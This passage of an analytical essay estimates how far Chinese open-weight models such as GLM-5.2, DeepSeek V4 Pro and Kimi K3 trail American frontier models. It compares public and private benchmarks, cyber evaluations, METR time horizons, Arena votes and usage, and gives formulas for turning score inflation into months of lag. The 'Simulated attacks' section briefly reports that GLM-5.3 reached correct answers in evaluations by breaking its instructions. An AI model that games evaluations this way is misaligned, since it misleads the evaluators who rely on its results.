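Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and placed its coding ability roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That makes the lag about six months overall and four months in cyber.

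Zhipu's claim was about coding, while CAISI's six-month figure also covers maths and science, so the two aren't directly comparable. But CAISI disputed the coding claim itself, noting that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own uncontaminated software test.

The drop in the estimated lag from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 is poor evidence that China was catching up. The July suite had no abstract reasoning test, while V4 Pro had been tested on ARC-AGI-2, which gave one of its worst results. The July suite also included a new public hacking test, ExploitBench. PortBench was the only private capability test left, and if CAISI kept its equal weights, it counted for about an eighth of the overall result.

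The next table compares scores on SWE-bench Verified and PortBench for every model that has both. The figures for V4 Pro, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 come from May, and the rest from July. Log-odds are in brackets, and the last column is the drop from the public test to the private one.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% (1.11) | 41.7% (−0.34) | 1.45 |
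| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% (1.05) | 44% (−0.24) | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% (0.99) | 41% (−0.36) | 1.36 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% (1.32) | 60% (0.41) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% (1.45) | 78.0% (1.27) | 0.18 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% (1.91) | 60.7% (0.43) | 1.48 |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% (2.15) | 80.1% (1.39) | 0.76 |

GLM-5.2 looks badly inflated compared with GPT-5.5. It trails by 0.34 on the public test and by 1.60 on the private one. Its net inflation is its own drop minus GPT-5.5's, or 1.45 − 0.18 = 1.27. CAISI's published errors imply a standard error of about 0.29 for that figure, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

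Measured against Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 shows almost no inflation. It trails by 0.80 on the public test and 0.77 on the private one, a difference of −0.03 with a standard error of about 0.30. Opus 4.8 is the natural reference for Zhipu's claim. When CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified, which is public, GLM-5.2 was already 12 points behind Opus 4.8, so Zhipu and CAISI disagree about coding even on a public test. The disagreement may come from Zhipu's choice of coding benchmarks or from how each side ran them.

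GPT-5.4 mini is the most informative comparison for V4 Pro because the two had nearly the same public score. They also fell by nearly the same amount on PortBench, so whatever made V4 Pro do so much worse on the private test affected a small American model too. PortBench may be hard for smaller or cheaper models. Or small models everywhere may have inflated SWE-bench scores, in which case V4 Pro's score is too high but no more so than GPT-5.4 mini's.

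Unlike the other models' scores, GPT-5.5's hardly fell. It may be unusually good at writing whole programs, or its SWE-bench score may be unusually free of inflation. The five American models' drops range from 0.18 to 1.48 and average 0.94, while the two Chinese models' drops average 1.37. The difference of about 0.4 is weak evidence of some net inflation in the Chinese models' scores, but the drops vary so much among so few models that this could easily be due to which ones CAISI tested. Results from GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 alone would not have justified a confident answer.

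An American model also shows a suspicious pattern. Between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79% to 87%, while the PortBench score rose only from 60% to 60.7%. One would expect this if some of the gain was specific to SWE-bench. However, the standard error on Opus 4.8's PortBench score is four points, so a modest real improvement could have gone undetected.

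These calculations treat each PortBench task as pass or fail, but CAISI reports the percentage of hidden test cases that the new program passes. A score of 41.7% might mean that GLM-5.2 copied some tools perfectly and failed on the others, or that it got most of them partly right. Log-odds describe the first case reasonably well and the second only roughly. The choice of scale matters for the comparison with Opus 4.8, because in percentage points GLM-5.2's deficit grew from 12 to 19. The deficit to GPT-5.5 grew from 6 points to 36, a large change on either scale.

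PortBench also tests a different skill from SWE-bench Verified, since models must rewrite a program in a new language instead of repairing a bug in an existing one. Even a reliable difference between the drops would therefore reflect both inflation and ordinary differences in skill.

### The cyber result

CAISI calculated GLM-5.2's cyber ability separately from its overall ability. It used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon researchers with 41 recent security flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI counts how many of 16 milestones the model reaches, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the milestones, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

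Zhipu published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2, so it had no advertised cyber result to inflate. The model was still closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, which is some evidence that its cyber ability is real. UK AISI ran its own narrow cyber tasks and also placed GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6, four to seven months behind. CAISI's estimate of four months is at the low end of that range.

### Objections to CAISI's results

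Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. In May CAISI promised an in-depth description, but in early December NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, listed none among the centre's publications. CAISI's two reports describe the type of task but don't give an example or say how many tasks there are. OpenAI discovered the faulty marking in SWE-bench Verified only because engineers went through the tasks one by one, and PortBench could have similar faults. Its design offers some protection, because the model has the original program and can see what the copy should do. CAISI could show the test to a few trusted outsiders without publishing it.

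CAISI's private test questions are more exposed to American companies than to Chinese ones. CAISI runs open-weight models on servers it controls, so Zhipu and DeepSeek never receive the questions. It tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services, so it has to send the questions outside its own servers each time. If any of them ended up in training data, later American models would have an advantage and the estimated lag would be too long. CAISI's results show no sign of this, but the risk grows with each round of testing.

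Critics also point out that the US government has a stake in the answer. CAISI has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its mandate, which includes evaluating "U.S. and adversary" systems and helping ensure American dominance of international standards. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the chip export controls and has Zhipu on its trade blacklist. CAISI announced the results of its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in autumn 2025, under a headline about "shortcomings and risks".

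It is less clear which answer the government would prefer. A long lag suggests that export controls are working, while a short one helps to justify new restrictions. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warned that the six-month lead no longer held and, in the same passage, cited NIST's finding that Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu's, also used the finding. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quoted it while criticising Zhipu for releasing the model without meaningful safeguards.

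Estimates from outside the government are a better check than guesses about motives, and several agree with CAISI. Epoch's index also places V4 Pro next to GPT-5. It puts GLM-5.2 about seven to eight months behind, which is further than CAISI does. On cyber skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with the four-month lag implied by CAISI's match for its predecessor. The Artificial Analysis index gives much shorter lags for both models, but it uses a different mix of tests. Chinese models don't always do worse on private tests. GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on Lebovic's unpublished hacking scenarios.

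CAISI committed to its suite in advance, but this only partly answers the charge that it picks convenient tests. The May report doesn't cite a dated public list, so readers have to take the commitment on trust. A commitment for one evaluation also leaves CAISI free to change the suite for the next, as it did between May and July. CAISI does publish its formula and, in the May report, its weights, so anyone who disagrees with the weighting can challenge it. NIST's own guidance recommends that evaluators use an explicit statistical model for this kind of analysis.

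The last group of objections concerns prompts and software. CAISI ran the maths tests in July with a prompt that Zhipu recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it, which is more than the difference between most of the models on those tests. CAISI's own scores also vary between rounds. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the July assessment and 24% in the joint tests of Kimi K3 that UK AISI and CAISI published later that month, a difference of nearly three standard errors.

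For tasks that take many steps, CAISI gives every model the same simple agent program and the same text budget. Text a model reads counts for only a fraction as much against the budget as text it writes. Giving every model the same budget is fair in one sense, but it favours those that use less text. In the disguised-code experiment by Chen and colleagues, a smaller DeepSeek model read far more text than GPT-5.1. If V4 Pro works the same way, it may run out of budget on PortBench more often than GPT-5.5 does. A customer willing to pay for more text might then see a smaller gap than CAISI did.

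CAISI reports that it reproduced the developers' own results on GPQA Diamond for V4 Pro, and on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 for GLM-5.2. This is good evidence that it installed the models correctly. For GLM-5.2, the match also suggests that the compressed version CAISI used, which appears to be the one Zhipu serves to its own customers, performs about as well as the original.

But GPQA and AIME consist of questions that a model answers in one go, without an agent program or many steps, so reproducing scores on them is weak evidence about PortBench, the hacking tests or SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's score for V4 Pro was 0.38 lower in log-odds than DeepSeek's, a difference almost as large as the 0.40 gap CAISI found between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the same test. CAISI's scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' for all models, and if the shortfall is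 the same for every model, it does not change the lag.

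## Checking a model in real use

Private tests keep their questions secret, but they are still limited to tasks that a computer can mark. Real-use evidence comes from work that people wanted done, close simulations of that work, and users' choices among several models. This evidence is the most likely to reveal shallow imitation, but it is hard to interpret because a model's price, the software around it and users' tastes all affect the result. As with fresh and private tests, the useful comparison is with American models that have the same benchmark scores.

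### Long tasks timed against people

The research nonprofit METR measures how long a task an AI model can finish, based on the time a skilled person needs for it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its hundred-odd software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes.

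METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about level with frontier models from late 2024. This lag of roughly half a year or slightly more is close to the seven-month average on Epoch AI's index, so METR's results give no sign that the index overstated DeepSeek's abilities. METR's log runs to May 2026, but the newest Chinese model in it is Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking from November 2025. Several much stronger Chinese models have come out since that model. METR says that it cannot promise complete coverage, and open-weight models take extra work because METR must find a hosting company that runs them correctly and keeps no copy of the private tasks.

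A pseudonymous forum user, louismegatron, in *louismegatron's shortform*, used METR's data to compare Chinese models with American ones released at about the same time. The measure was how many attempts the Chinese model would need to match one attempt by its rival. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

r = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With two attempts at each task, DeepSeek's R1-0528 matched OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and K2 Thinking matched OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* reports one exception, in which K2 Thinking did not match Claude Opus 4.5. By the formula, a model needs a 29% success rate per attempt to reach 50% in two attempts. K2 Thinking must therefore have succeeded less than 29% of the time on tasks that Opus 4.5 finished half the time, although the two models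 came out in the same month.

The formula overstates the weaker model's success rate with retries because it treats attempts as independent. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, a second attempt would raise its overall success rate from 50% to 58%, whereas the formula gives 75%. A user would also have to recognise which attempt had worked.

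American models have since become too capable for METR's original tasks, which give unreliable results for time horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the skills most relevant to AI research and development were becoming harder to measure.

Timed tasks can also overstate how well any model performs at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated time horizons from ECI scores and compared them with OpenAI's and Google's figures for agents used inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam discusses the objection that some of this difference may come from staff giving agents impossible tasks. But METR warns that its tasks are cleaner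 than real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The shortfall matters for the lag only if Chinese models fall further short than American ones, and that cannot be determined from the figures of two American companies.

### Ordinary office work

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt per task without help, a workspace with a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for the lead, but no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight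 models struggled even on those.

This fits shallow imitation, but it also fits a model that is several months behind. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had much higher ECI scores than any open-weight model, so they should have won either way. To find inflation, Epoch would have had to include American models from the previous winter or spring with the same ECI scores as the open-weight ones. Eleven tasks with one attempt each would also be too few to detect a modest difference.

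A test of tax work allows a rough version of that comparison. *DAYJOB*, from Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, measures how well agents do the work of particular professions. The table lists the tax results and ECI scores of four models that Epoch rates within three points of one another.

| Model | ECI | Tax tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba, China) | 156.4 | 20.3% |
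| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 157 | 18.3% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | 157.3 | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 154.6 | 10.3% |

K3 did worse than the American model with almost the same ECI, and Qwen did better. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 did better still, scoring 21.4%, close to the 22% scored by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol has an ECI of 168, more than ten points above any Chinese model in Epoch's September table. Tax is one narrow field, and all of these models failed most of the tasks, so small differences in method could change their order. Still, of the three Chinese models, only K3 did worse on this practical work than its benchmark scores suggested.

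### Simulated attacks

Cybersecurity has the most detailed simulations of real operations. A week after K3's release in July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its cyber skills. They tested it on the public benchmark ExploitBench and a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

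| Outcome | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks, of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Tasks reaching the most severe outcome, of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, and clearly worse than the best American models. If two models were equally good, a split as lopsided as one complete attack to seven would happen by chance only about one time in 50.

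The ExploitBench score understates the gap at the top. Because it includes partial progress, K3's 32% looks close to the 41% that CAISI had measured for GPT-5.5 earlier in the month. But K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest American models did so on almost half of the tasks. How often a model achieves that outcome matters more to a defender who cares only about finished attacks.

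The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the goal. These conditions make every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-guarded company. The institutes also switched off the safeguards on the American models, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary customer of the American models would therefore have got less help than those models' results imply.

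The token limit may have held K3 back, as CAISI's text budget may have held back V4 Pro. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that its usual set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the result. It could if K3 had copied the surface of American models' work without gaining the ability to sustain a long plan. But *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), describes K3 as a move away from Moonshot's earlier reliance on distillation and reinforcement learning, towards much larger pretraining. The joint assessment cannot settle the question because it compares K3 with the strongest American models of the day, not with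 older ones that had similar general scores.

UK AISI made that kind of comparison for two earlier models. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. GLM-5.2's lag on ECI was 6.9 to 8.3 months, so its general scores had not overstated how close it was to the frontier in a long simulated operation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. That points to a lag of more than seven months, in line with V4 Pro's 8.5 months on ECI without Epoch's one-point allowance.

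Epoch AI's figure for cybersecurity combines several benchmarks. In October 2026, Barry placed open-weight models six to seven months behind. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber version of ECI, between GPT-5.4 at 157 in March and GPT-5.5 at 162 in April, while the closed frontier had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Barry measured the lag as of October, after GLM-5.3's release. SemiAnalysis wrote about GLM-5.3 on 21 August, so the model's lag at release was at most about four to five and a half months.

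A model can also score well in a simulation by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the AI security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks, but in separate evaluations it reached the right answers by breaking its instructions. An automatic marker would count those answers as successes. METR screens every model's runs for this kind of cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones.

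Results on real software are harder to dismiss than benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Even if its benchmark scores are somewhat inflated, GLM-5.3 has dangerous abilities against software that millions of people use.

### Why votes are a weak check

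On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, in which a lead of d points means that voters should prefer the leading model with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On Arena's web-development leaderboard in late April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had 1,565 points and Kimi K2.6 had 1,529, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*. The 36-point lead means voters would choose Opus 4.7 over Kimi K2.6 about 55% of the time. Two models that differ a great deal on hard tasks can still get similar numbers of votes, because most requests are easy enough for both and voters can't always spot mistakes. In Gudibande and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers rated the imitation models about as highly as ChatGPT because the models got the style right.

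Stanford's figure of 2.7% for the US–China gap comes from a leaderboard of this kind, where percentage differences between ratings have little meaning. At ratings of around 1,500, 2.7% is about 40 points, which predicts that voters will prefer the American model 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the predicted votes would stay the same but the gap would fall to 1.6%. Neither percentage measures the lag in months.

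Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that it had tuned for conversation. That version ranked near the top, but the one Meta released ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper published later that month, found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best result. As an invented example, suppose a developer enters 20 equally good versions and chance moves each rating by about ten points. The highest rating will be roughly 19 points too high, which is about half of a 40-point gap.

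That practice does not favour China in particular. The paper found that Arena gave closed models, most of them American, a larger share of the votes and the accompanying data than open ones. American developers may therefore have had more chance to tune their models to voters' tastes, which would make the lag look longer on the leaderboard than it is.

Votes can differ widely from other tests. K3 placed first in the web development vote, ahead of Claude Fable 5, but it beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Either K3 is unusually good at making attractive web pages, or it is good at what voters notice in them. Someone who needs attractive web pages may not care which, but the vote is little help in estimating a general lag.

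### Usage, revenue and price

Market share can help check a model's quality, since customers pay for what works, but the result depends on whether it is measured by revenue or by the amount of text processed. Huxiu put the combined annual revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at about $2 billion in August 2026, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. In the same month, Cloutier and colleagues reported that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March.

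Price explains much of the contrast. UK AISI compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. If V4 Pro did a fifth of such tasks and Opus 4.5 did the rest, V4 Pro would earn only about 0.6% of the revenue, despite being equally able to do them.

Open weights widen the gap further, because a company that runs K3 on its own machines or rents it from a host like Fireworks may pay Moonshot little or nothing. Low revenue is therefore not evidence that Chinese models are weak. Customers may also choose a cheaper model that they know is worse, so heavy use doesn't show that Chinese models have caught up. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that a study by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, put these models four months behind and found them much cheaper.

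Usage would be more informative if prices were equal, or if analysts could see which model customers used for their hardest work. A company that sends routine requests to K3 and difficult ones to Fable 5 has judged the two models, but published token and revenue totals don't show that judgement.

### What regular users prefer

SemiAnalysis staff preferred Fable 5 to K3 for their daily work, even though K3 scored higher on the composite of agentic benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues had put together there. The team had chosen newer benchmarks to limit memorisation. They attribute the mismatch to the better products Anthropic has built around its model, such as the coding tool Claude Code, and to the limits of benchmarks, which developers can practise for and which are an imperfect stand-in for real work.

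Only the second reason is inflation, and the team doesn't say how much of the preference it explains. The team's earlier experience lends some support to the first reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on the composite, but users had a better experience with Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's cruder coding software at the time. Both models are American, so scores and user experience can differ in this way even between models from the same country. A fairer comparison would run K3 and Fable inside the same software, without telling staff which was which.

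The same team now rates Chinese models much more highly. It says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, despite the market panic over its scores, but that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic so much money. If so, the gap between scores and usefulness was much wider for R1 than for the models of 2026, and a discount based on R1 would underestimate K3.

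Other practitioners rate some Chinese models above their scores. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked the leading developers' best models in July 2026 and put K3 third, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It put GLM-5.2 fifth, ahead of Meta's and Google's entries and three places above Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Epoch's index puts Qwen ahead of GLM-5.2, at 153.6 to 152.0, but that gap is within the index's margin of error, so it doesn't contradict the Interconnects ranking. The ranking also fits Lebovic's finding that an earlier GLM model was better at hacking than its reputation suggested, and an earlier Qwen model much worse than its public scores suggested.

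## Converting inflation into months

Fresh, private and real-use tests can show that a model's scores on familiar benchmarks are too high, but they measure the excess in percentage points or log-odds, while lag is measured in months. *How far behind are open models*, which the WeirdML team published in May 2026, is the only study that gives the difference directly in months.

### One lag on public tests, another on private ones

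The study covers 17 benchmarks. The nine public ones include GPQA Diamond, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam (a broad set of very hard questions). The eight private ones are WeirdML, SimpleBench (everyday reasoning), FictionLiveBench (understanding long stories), METR's time horizons, two sets of FrontierMath problems and two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles.

The team used threshold crossing, setting thresholds five percentage points apart on most benchmarks. They dated each of the about 110 resulting measurements by the open model's release and smoothed them into one curve for public tests and one for private tests. At the end of May 2026, the public curve showed a lag of roughly four to six months and the private curve a lag of eight to ten. Ihle (2026), who runs WeirdML, described the private gap as almost twice the public one.

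The results since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, were nearly the same when the team counted only Chinese open models. Before that, the Chinese models were further behind. Both curves were lowest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and have risen since. The two sets share no benchmarks, so the team takes the curves' similar shape as a sign, though not proof, that the trend is real.

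These lags are not comparable with the nearest-model lags for a single release. A reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind at one ARC-AGI-2 threshold when more recent American models had scored about as well. The team agreed that K2.5 was less than ten months behind. But it was the first open model to pass a threshold that a closed model had passed ten months earlier, and the method counts every such wait. The public and private figures are both calculated this way, so they can still be compared with each other.

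### Why the difference is not all inflation

The midpoints of the two ranges are five and nine months, a difference of four. Attributing the whole difference to inflation assumes that the public and private tests differ only in whether their questions are secret.

The benchmarks also differ in subject. The team grouped them by subject and found the longest lag in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private. It suspects that secrecy matters more than subject, but its data cannot separate the two effects. Interconnects instead suggests that open models are very far behind on a few tests unlike anything in their training, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, and unexpectedly strong on many others. Lags on other outside tests are also shorter than eight to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that UK AISI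 now estimates a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning that uses photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

Luck also lengthens the lags. The first model past a threshold tends to be one that scored above its true accuracy, and benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones. Suppose ten closed models and three open ones all have a true accuracy of 48%, and chance adds an error to each score with a standard deviation of about three points. The best closed score will typically be about 4.6 points too high and the best open score about 2.5, so the closed group will look two points ahead. This affects both curves, especially when a test is small and noisy.

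Two problems lengthen the lag measured on private benchmarks in particular. First, to keep their questions secret, the WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise to store nothing. A misconfigured host can make a model slightly worse, and such faults are hard to detect. Second, the closed companies have had exposure to FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, which together account for four of the eight private benchmarks.

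The public lag may be too short for reasons other than leaked questions. Developers often test their own models with more generous settings than an outside evaluator would use, and a single evaluator ran every model in the same way on only three of the nine public benchmarks. For Humanity's Last Exam, the team added five open models by hand from public or self-reported results, and every first crossing by an open model on that test comes from those five.

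No benchmark tests every model, so the team also had to decide which crossings to count. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the first decisions by judging whether an untested model would have passed the threshold sooner. The team overruled it several times, always to accept a measurement it had rejected. The reasons are public. The 110 measurements are not fully independent, since one strong release can pass thresholds on several benchmarks at once.

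Four months is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of how much leaked questions and practice on public tests shorten the measured lag. Most of the problems with the estimate lengthen the private lag or shorten the public one. But developers also train on tasks that resemble private tests, which biases the estimate downward, and the team speculates that the lag on real work is longer still.

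### Four ways to correct a lag

The simplest correction is to use only private tests, which avoids the need to estimate inflation. The investor Gradient compares open and closed models on private evaluations that run every model in the same software. The drawback is that private scores are scarce. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 entries in the ECI, and the WeirdML study's eight private benchmarks account for ten of them (FrontierMath appears four times). A new Chinese model may have one or two private scores, or none.

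An analyst can instead report the public and private lags side by side, as the WeirdML team did. This requires no assumption about the cause of the difference and shows readers how much the estimate depends on the choice of tests. But it also leaves them with two answers, so people arguing for and against tighter export controls can each quote the one that supports their case.

A third option is to estimate the trailing model's net inflation, subtract it from the model's score, and find when the frontier reached the lower score. This works for any model rated on a scale that also has past frontier scores, and readers who disagree with the inflation estimate can substitute their own. Its weakness is that the estimate usually comes from a handful of fresh or private tests.

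The most thorough correction refits the ability scale with an extra term for public tests. Added to the ECI formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the term would give

log-odds of expected score = a × (C + g × P − D)

where C, D and a are ability, difficulty and slope as before, P is 1 for a public benchmark and 0 for a private one, and g is the number of points by which the model looks better on public tests. The computer estimates g together with everything else, and the analyst calculates the lag from C alone.

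The fit can measure only the differences in g between models, not how inflated any one model is, because adding two points to every model's g and to every public benchmark's difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Those differences are net inflation, which is the only measure of inflation needed to estimate a lag.

Refitting uses every score and corrects each model separately, but it needs private scores for the models that matter. Epoch includes a model once four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. If all four come from public tests, g can't be estimated from them. An analyst could give all Chinese open-weight models the same g, but that would treat GLM 5.1 like Qwen 3.5, which did far worse on private hacking tests. A compromise is to estimate g separately for each model and pull the estimates for poorly measured models towards the group's average.

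The term also picks up any other difference between public and private benchmarks, including subject. *GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, shows how to avoid this. Its 615 public and 205 private questions have almost the same spread of difficulty. Its developers estimated the difficulties once from all the questions, then scored 47 model configurations separately on each set. The two scores typically differed by only 0.13 in log-odds, and no model did systematically better on the public questions. This is consistent with the WeirdML study, because GIM's public questions had probably had little time to reach training data. The result suggests that matched public and private sets give a clean baseline for tracking inflation as it develops.

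Another candidate for the extra term is whether a model's training data ended before or after the benchmark came out. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this and found it doesn't work. In one set of 12 models, nine of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean comparison. With 69 models, the estimated effect on GSM-8K was strongly positive or clearly negative depending on how they averaged the questions. The few old models were also much weaker, which confounded age with ability. Even knowing that a model was exposed to a test doesn't show how much the exposure changed its score (*LeakScale*, 2026).

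### From points to months

The discount method can be written as a short formula. Suppose the frontier's published score rises by r points a year. The trailing model has a published score of S, which is too high by I_T points, and the frontier models' scores are too high by I_F points. In real ability, the trailing model equals the frontier model whose published score F satisfies

F − I_F = S − I_T

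Rearranging gives F = S − (I_T − I_F) = S − N, where N is net inflation. The analyst should therefore look for the date on which the frontier passed S − N instead of S. On a line that rises by r points a year, that date is N/r years earlier, so

corrected lag = raw lag + net inflation ÷ frontier speed

Kimi K3 has an ECI of 157.3, a score the frontier's trend line passed 5.1 months before K3's release. Nobody has measured K3's net inflation, but if it were three points, for illustration, the correction at Epoch AI's frontier speed of 14 points a year would be 3 ÷ 14 = 0.21 years, or 2.6 months. The corrected lag would then be 7.7 months. This matches the trend line, which passed the corrected score of 154.3 in late November 2025.

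For a forward-looking lag, the analyst divides by the trailing group's rate of improvement instead. If that group gains ten points a year, the same three points add 3.6 months.

Fresh tests measure net inflation in log-odds on one benchmark. To convert it into ECI points, the analyst divides by the benchmark's slope, a, because an excess of I in log-odds has the same effect on the expected score as I/a extra points of ability. Epoch gives slopes of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty. Net inflation of 0.4, about the size of the weak hint in CAISI's software tests, would equal five ECI points (4.3 months) at WeirdML's slope and 1.9 points (1.6 months) at ARC-AGI's.

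That converted figure applies to a single benchmark. If a model has ten equally informative scores and one is inflated by five points, its ECI rises by only about half a point. For a model's ECI to be three points too high, most of its public scores must be inflated. If public tests carried 80% of the weight, they would have to be inflated by nearly four points on average for that to happen.

### Inflation that both sides share

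If scores on both sides are equally inflated, N is zero and the lag needs no correction. The American inflation to subtract is that of the older frontier model in the match. Today's American inflation would be the wrong number if American scores have become more inflated since then.

Xiao and Cheng's main result suggests that contamination was mostly of this shared kind among older models. They took existing results for 47 public models from Chinese and Western developers and compared each model's scores on the original and reworded questions of four benchmarks. They also had 74 models that researchers had trained under known conditions, most of them on leaked tests. Leaking the test raised scores on the original questions by 19 percentage points relative to the reworded ones, so the method could detect contamination.

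Ranking the public models by reworded questions instead of the originals hardly changed their order. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed uneven contamination that a second check confirmed. The largest excess was 16 points, for the Chinese model Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, from Alibaba, on GSM-8K.

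Inflation too small to change a ranking can still change a lag estimate, however. In Xiao and Cheng's simulation, the ranking changed appreciably only once half the models had an advantage of about 16 points on half the questions. In 95% of their cases, the excess was at most 3.5 points, which would not change the ranking. But at a score of 50%, 3.5 points is 0.14 in log-odds, which is worth 0.6 months on a test with ARC-AGI's slope and 1.5 months on one with WeirdML's. Like a fresh test, rewording misses practice on similar tasks, and the models in the sample are several generations old.

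### Checking the formula against Epoch's figures

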